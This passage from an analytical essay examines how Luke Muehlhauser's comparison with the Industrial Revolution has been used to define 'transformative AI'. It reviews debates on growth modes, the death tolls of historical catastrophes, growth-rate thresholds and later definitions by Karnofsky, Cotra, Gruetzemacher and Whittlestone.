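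Neither persuaded the other, and the data before 1500 are too poor to settle the matter. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists these analyses but offers no considered view. The group's own very crude graph of output against doubling time puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) disagrees with both views. He finds that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, the break around 1830 was one of several smaller ones.

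### Should another such change surprise us?

If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, history contains one such change since writing began, or two if farming counts, which is too few to say how often they happen. AI Impacts concludes that if the Industrial Revolution was a wild departure from trend, specific developments of the time probably caused it, most likely new technologies. It would then be an example of technology changing the whole world economy, and one would have to judge each new technology on its merits.

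Hanson thinks another change in growth mode is likely, and that the decades before it may look quite ordinary because growth within each mode is steady. He calculated that if the next speed-up is as large as one of the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks, and that this could begin within a century. He called these suggestions fantastic, but added that accurate predictions of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. However, his sample has only three speed-ups, and one of them is the step from the growth of animal brains over 550 million years to the growth of the human economy.

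If Roodman's model is right, growth should accelerate further, and the steady growth of recent decades needs explaining. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, about the same pace as in the half-century before. Christiano took the looser view that growth accelerates from time to time and may well do so again. He thought even "maybe, maybe not" was a big step away from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel thought there was less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed. These views differ on how likely another such change is, but it is possible under all of them.

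### The deadliest catastrophes

So far the changes have mostly been gains. Muehlhauser also asked what it would take to cause a "reverse industrial revolution", in which well-being falls back to its pre-industrial level, or lower, within a century or two. Human extinction would obviously qualify. To get a sense of lesser disasters, he estimated the share of the world's population that died in the worst events on record. These are the main ones:

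| Catastrophe | Years | Share of world population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345-1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206-1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion (China) | 755-763 | 5.6% |
| Fall of the Xin Dynasty (China) | 9-24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty (China) | 1635-1662 | 4.6% |
| First World War and 1918 flu | 1914-1919 | 4.1% |
| Second World War | 1939-1945 | 2.9% |

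Muehlhauser counted only events that took three decades or less. The limit keeps the events comparable, but it leaves out the European conquest of the Americas, whose deaths built up over centuries. It also cuts off the Mongol conquests at Genghis Khan's death, though they went on for decades afterwards.

For wars and atrocities, Muehlhauser relied on a 2011 book by Matthew White, whose figures tended to match those Muehlhauser had worked out himself. He had first tried Wikipedia but found it unreliable. Its lowest estimate for deaths in the Second World War was 65 million, while the median of the historians' estimates White collected was 50 million. Yet the 2.9% in Muehlhauser's own table corresponds to about 66 million deaths, and the median estimate would give 2.2%.

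The older tolls are much less certain. *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, cites an estimate of 11 to 15 million deaths for Genghis Khan, compared with White's 40 million. That would reduce the share of the world's population killed from 9.5% to 3% or 4%. For the An Lushan Rebellion, White first gave 36 million, the number of people missing from Chinese census records, which would have been about 15% of the world's population. He later counted only 13 million, since officials in a collapsing state may have lost track of taxpayers.

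Muehlhauser had to estimate the Black Death's toll himself. His lowest plausible figure, 20.9 million, assumes that the plague killed a quarter of Europe's 75 million people, a similar or slightly larger share in Egypt, Syria and nearby areas, and almost no one in Asia. His highest, 68.0 million, assumes that it killed 60% of 80 million Europeans and adds more deaths in the Middle East and North Africa. It also includes 15 million deaths in Asia, though he had found no direct evidence of deaths on that scale there. He then took the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is 37.7 million. The 9.7% in his table is therefore the middle of a range from about 5% to 18%.

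Later research hasn't narrowed the range of estimates for the Black Death's toll. In 2005 the historian Ole Benedictow estimated that it killed about 60% of Europe's population, and in 2021 he raised this to 65%, according to The New York Times (2022). In *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), a chapter of his history of the plague, he says the usual estimates of a quarter or a third have flimsy grounds at best. Asimov Press reports two other recent estimates, 51-58% of Europe from the historian John Aberth and about 39% of western Europe from the economists Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama. If Benedictow is right, deaths in Europe alone came to about 13% of the world's population.

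Ancient pollen suggests that such totals are too high. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (2022) used samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries to see where farming had collapsed. The plague devastated some regions but had little or no effect in others, so applying death rates from the well-documented places to the whole continent is risky. Muehlhauser's wide range still looks reasonable, but his middle figure is only a rough compromise.

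### How many deaths would it take?

None of these disasters seems to have changed the long-run path of human well-being, or even of world population. Muehlhauser writes that populations typically recovered from such losses within a few decades. That seems optimistic for the Black Death. In the figures De Long used, world population fell from 370 million in 1340 to 350 million in 1400, then recovered and reached 425 million in 1500.

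He hesitated to draw comfort from the medieval cases, because a fast-growing modern economy might be easier to derail. When population pressed against the food supply, there was little steady progress for a plague to interrupt, even if it killed a tenth of humanity. He started from the worst disaster since industrialisation, the First World War and the flu that followed it, which together killed about 4.1% of the world's population and did not come close to reversing its progress. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously at about four times that loss, or 16.4%, which he rounded to 15% to avoid false precision. In 2017 that meant about 1.1 billion deaths.

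No evidence supports the multiplier of four, and Muehlhauser calls the guess somewhat arbitrary. The 4.1% is uncertain too. He assumed that the flu killed 60 million people, but the study he relied on gives about 50 million and allows for as many as 100 million. With those figures, the same method gives a threshold from 14% to 25%. More importantly, history shows only that the modern world survived a loss of about 4%. The danger could begin at 7% or at 40%. Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compared humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who knows very little about saplings. The sapling has survived every shock so far, but that gives its keeper little reason to think it would survive losing 40% of its branches.

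Muehlhauser sounds more confident about the threshold in the companion post, where it is the third of his speculations. He writes there that it would seemingly take a lot of deaths, maybe 15% of the world's population or more, to knock civilisation off its current path. In the essay, 15% is only the point at which he would begin to worry seriously. He found the history slightly reassuring about, for example, a biological disaster that killed 100 million people. (He put this at less than 1% of the world's population, but it was about 1.3% in 2017.) The comparison with 1918 supports him on a disaster of that size, provided that deaths are the main damage.

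Muehlhauser warned that an event could set human well-being back as far as a reverse industrial revolution would without killing a billion people in a few decades. A much smaller loss of life could be enough, depending on who died and what else happened. He gives the example of a worldwide authoritarian regime.

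## How has the essay been used to define transformative AI, and does the yardstick work?

Muehlhauser wanted his scale to help people choose between causes, and he tested it on a universal cure for cancer. He cites an estimate that such a cure would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. It would add less elsewhere, because cancer takes about a quarter fewer years of life per person worldwide than in the United States. He presumed the economic gains would be roughly similar in size and the effects on his other measures smaller still. World life expectancy rose by about 36 years after the Industrial Revolution, so even the American gain would be only about 8% as large.

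Muehlhauser had no precise estimates for the two developments he ranked far above a cure for cancer: AI able to automate most human labour and the prevention of a large nuclear war. He wrote only that their effects were "very probably vastly greater". That is easy to believe of preventing a nuclear war. For AI, a lot depends on who would own the machines and how everyone else would live, and his data have no bearing on that. The cancer comparison is still useful because it shows that a medical advance most people would call transformative falls far short of what Muehlhauser means by the word.

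### The 2019 post

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it. He attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. In response, he reproduced his chart of the six measures and pointed out that the transition after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second and third industrial revolutions".

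Muehlhauser later described the lines as measures of "human empowerment and well-being". In the essay, he had counted energy, technology and political freedom as kinds of empowerment but treated them all as parts of well-being. The new label is more accurate and partly addresses the complaint that energy and weapons don't belong in a study of how well people live.

The comparison with the later industrial revolutions is weaker than it looks, because Muehlhauser's "after" period runs from 1800 to 2000 and so includes electricity, the car and the computer. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, only about a tenth of the rise in income per person had happened by 1900. For energy capture in the West, a little over a quarter of the rise had happened by then. Muehlhauser therefore compared the whole industrial era with two of its parts, and gave the first industrial revolution credit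 for much that came with the later ones.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments within a few decades would more or less "lock in" an effect of that size from AI, but did not necessarily expect the full effect by then. He compared this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it came much later.

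The post also repeats the forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a view Muehlhauser called very contentious and did not defend there. The forecast came from Karnofsky's 2016 post, where he said he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to expert surveys because he suspected the respondents were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three friends who were AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

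Karnofsky was forecasting AI that fit his detailed definition, but the chart illustrates his rough one. Without the footnote, a reader could easily take 10% as the chance that the curves for income and life expectancy would visibly bend again by 2036, a forecast he did not make.

### Three levels of "transformative"

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) makes the fullest academic use of the essay. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that existing definitions of transformative AI are vague. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and another covers everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. They think even Karnofsky's definition leaves it unclear what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would be.

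They cite Muehlhauser's essay as support for the claim that the Industrial Revolution notably changed measures of human well-being. They also plot two of his data sources, De Long's output figures and Morris's war-making scores, on logarithmic axes from 2000 BCE onwards. The bend is still plain to see. (They label the war-making line a global average, although Morris scored only the most advanced societies.)

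For Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, a change is transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then sort such changes by how broad and how extreme they are:

| Level | What it changes | Historical example | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
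| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language interfaces, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems able to do most economically relevant tasks |

The scheme uses "transformative" for AI that matters about as much as electricity. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had reserved the word for a much larger change, which the scheme calls "radically transformative". Two people can therefore still use "transformative" for changes of very different size. The top level also has no numerical threshold. It requires effects "extreme enough" to change the measures radically, but readers have to decide what counts as radical.

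Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer the problem of electricity and computers by using "industrial revolution" for the whole shift to sustained growth that began with steam and coal, because no single technology seems to have caused a change that large. They suggest that AI may also be a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. This is reasonable, but it means AI has to match the entire industrial era.

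### Other writers and the same comparison

Writers have also used the chart outside AI. The blog post *When you see human history, in a single graph* (2018) reprints a long extract from a Vox article about it, which doesn't mention AI. Vox's writer pointed out that someone who saw these figures in 1800 might have concluded that the human condition could never change. Slow Boring's *Human history in the very long run* (2021) uses the chart to argue that steady progress is a recent and unusual experience. Its author used to dismiss the fear that automation could leave people worse off, because such fears had "always" been wrong. He became less sure after reading that farming had lowered living standards for thousands of years.

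Karnofsky kept writing about the same themes on his blog, Cold Takes, but drew mostly on other sources. In *Has life gotten better?*, he lists sixteen aspects of life and checks them mainly against charts from Our World in Data. He finds that nearly everything measurable has improved or stayed flat over the last couple of centuries, with exceptions such as deaths from drug use, which have risen since 1990. He found no good data on job satisfaction, or on meaning as distinct from life satisfaction. Changes in job satisfaction and meaning could be among the most important effects of AI that automates most work, and none of Muehlhauser's six measures would capture them.

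Karnofsky also returned to the phrase "empowerment and well-being" in *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*, where a table of world history gives six of its twelve columns to roughly the last 200 years. Neither post names Muehlhauser's essay. *Forecasting transformative AI*, in which Karnofsky explains a forecast of AI's arrival, defines transformative AI more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". It concentrates on AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. That focus makes it clearer how the change would come about, but not how large it would have to be.

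The term "transformative AI" has outlasted the arguments about how large a change it requires. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its programme on AI risks "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to make clear that it isn't opposed to the technology. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) describes AI as potentially the most important technological development in human history, but doesn't specify how large a change would count as transformative. Muehlhauser's 2019 explanation is still on the funder's website, under a note that some of the content may be outdated.

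### Measuring growth instead

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison in her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She started from Karnofsky's definition, but used the growth of the world economy in place of the six measures. By her rough figures, growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Transformative AI would have to cause another tenfold acceleration. If the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, it would have to grow by about 30%, which would double its size in under three years.

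The factor of ten depends on the choice of dates and data. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, output grows by 0.26% a year in the seventeenth century and by about 1.6% a year from 1850 to 1900, a sixfold acceleration. A sixfold or tenfold acceleration would be far outside recent experience, so the choice between them would rarely change whether AI counts as transformative.

A growth rate has a big advantage over the levels on Muehlhauser's chart because it includes time. Income per person rose about 8.5-fold between 1800 and 2000 without the new-goods adjustment. If it kept growing as it did from 1950 to 2000, at about 2.1% a year, it would rise 8.5-fold again in about a century without transformative AI. At 30% a year, with a constant population, the same increase would take about eight years. Someone who only compares the heights of the lines could therefore mistake another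 century of ordinary growth for a second industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's idea of a trajectory change avoids this mistake because it requires the curve to bend.

Output leaves out a great deal, however. Karnofsky's history summary cites an analysis that valued the gains in life expectancy over the last century or so at about as much as all measured growth in world output. If that is roughly right, measuring only growth would miss about half of the improvement. A growth threshold also doesn't show what caused the growth. If growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, it would be hard to say whether software had caused the acceleration.

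Others make the comparison without any measure of size. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2020 that AI was more profound than fire or electricity, a claim that can't be checked against anything. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with fifty years of computing for the way it spreads. Makrehchi likens AI to the Industrial Revolution because of features such as falling costs, standardised quality and the displacement of workers. AI could share all of these features and still have a much smaller effect than the Industrial Revolution did.

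Makrehchi does offer five tests for telling whether AI is still following the path of technologies such as electricity or has broken away from it. They ask whether:

- simple scaling trends still predict performance;
- AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight;
- audits and incident reports keep harm under control;
- computing power, energy and data remain limits;
- schools, labour markets and the law can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

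Only the last of the five includes even a rough number. But observers could apply all of them while events are under way, which they can't do with life expectancy or world income.

### How large is large enough?

Muehlhauser never gave a minimum size for a positive transformative change. He described his chart as a qualitative and "loosely quantitative" picture, and it clearly shows the difference in scale between transformative AI and an improvement like a better search engine. It works less well for doubtful cases, because the six measures changed by such different amounts. If AI made the world nine times richer but added only five years to life expectancy, it would match the Industrial Revolution on income but fall far short of it on health, and Muehlhauser has no rule for combining the two.

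Some of the essay's measures also can't rise by as much again. The measures of democracy and of freedom from extreme poverty are percentages, so they can't exceed 100. By 2000 most people had already escaped poverty as the essay defines it, so even a perfect future would produce a smaller rise than the one Muehlhauser charted. He acknowledged that one could choose a higher poverty line. That would be sensible for a future with AI, but the size of the gain would then depend on the line chosen.

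Disaster is easier to define on this scale, because the chart shows roughly how far well-being would have to fall in a "reverse industrial revolution". In a later post about grants for AI governance, Muehlhauser defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution, whether positive or negative. Narrow AI systems could meet this definition without being especially clever. In an unlikely worst case that Muehlhauser imagined, a few such systems automate key parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and become the main cause of an unintended war.

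A war like that would lower life expectancy, income and energy capture together, so the six measures could record it. Other disasters would be harder to see. If AI kept a worldwide dictatorship in power while making people richer and healthier, the democracy measure would collapse, but the other five might all rise. An AI arms race would raise the war-making score, which looks like progress on Muehlhauser's chart. The blogger who reprinted the Vox extract noticed this in 2018, and added that the growth in energy use and output was itself a threat to the climate.

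Karnofsky's other historical comparison, the agricultural revolution, is a clearer example. He argues that settled farming made life worse for the average person, in a Cold Takes post on the years from about 10,000 BCE to 1800. Slow Boring agrees, and describes how a growing population forced farmers to work harder for worse food while a small elite took the surplus. By Karnofsky's definition, AI that caused a similar transition would be transformative. But Muehlhauser's chart starts long after farming began, so a reader who knows the definition only from the chart will probably picture a transition that leaves people better off.

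### When is a change locked in?

The idea of lock-in allows for the decades that can pass between a technology and its effects, but it replaces something people can eventually measure with something they have to infer. To say that industrialisation was guaranteed by 1810, one would have to know what could still have stopped it, and historians don't agree on what caused it. Muehlhauser wrote only that it "may" have been guaranteed. People who lived through it also struggled to judge it. Slow Boring points out that Adam Smith showed little interest in the technology transforming Britain, while Marx saw its importance but wrongly expected it to impoverish workers. By one account, British working-class wages did not begin to rise until around 1840.

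Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use the term "lock-in", but to mean that a technology has become so widely used that it is very hard to change course, as with the QWERTY keyboard. This kind of lock-in is easier to observe, but a keyboard layout can be locked in without much effect on human welfare.

In Muehlhauser's defence, a funder doesn't need to know exactly when a transformation is locked in. If it waited for the trend in life expectancy to change before acting, it would probably be too late to influence the outcome. He wrote the 2019 post to explain how much Open Philanthropy thought was at stake, and a rough idea of the transformation's eventual size is enough for that. But a rough idea is a poor basis for settling a forecast, because two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2036 and still disagree about whether a transformation had been locked in.

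### The yardstick in late 2026

Karnofsky hoped his detailed definition would help people judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. Two of its three descriptions can't settle the question in 2026, because they require a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and no such transition has happened yet. Even if AI systems could already do everything human scientists do, they would qualify only after their inventions had changed the world.

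The description about jobs can be checked in the present, at least in principle. Karnofsky tied it to the jobs of 2016, which keeps the threshold fixed as people shift into work that machines can't do. Most of the world's workers in 2016 farmed, built, made, carried or sold things, or looked after people, so software could not do the majority of full-time jobs without capable robots. The alternative, doing the tasks that earned more than half of all wages, is easier for software because office work is better paid. But the AI has to work unaided, so a system that saves time but needs someone to check its output doesn't count, and it has to cost roughly the same as employing people.

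World output in 2026 is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so AI has not yet caused the acceleration in Cotra's definition. Muehlhauser's six measures would change even more slowly, since a very effective new medicine still takes years to reach most patients and longer to affect life expectancy.

The same test would have missed the Industrial Revolution when, Muehlhauser suggests, it may already have been locked in. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, world income per person grew no faster in the 50 years after 1800 than in the 50 years before. At that rate, it would have risen by less than 2% between 1800 and 1810, far too little for anyone at the time to notice.
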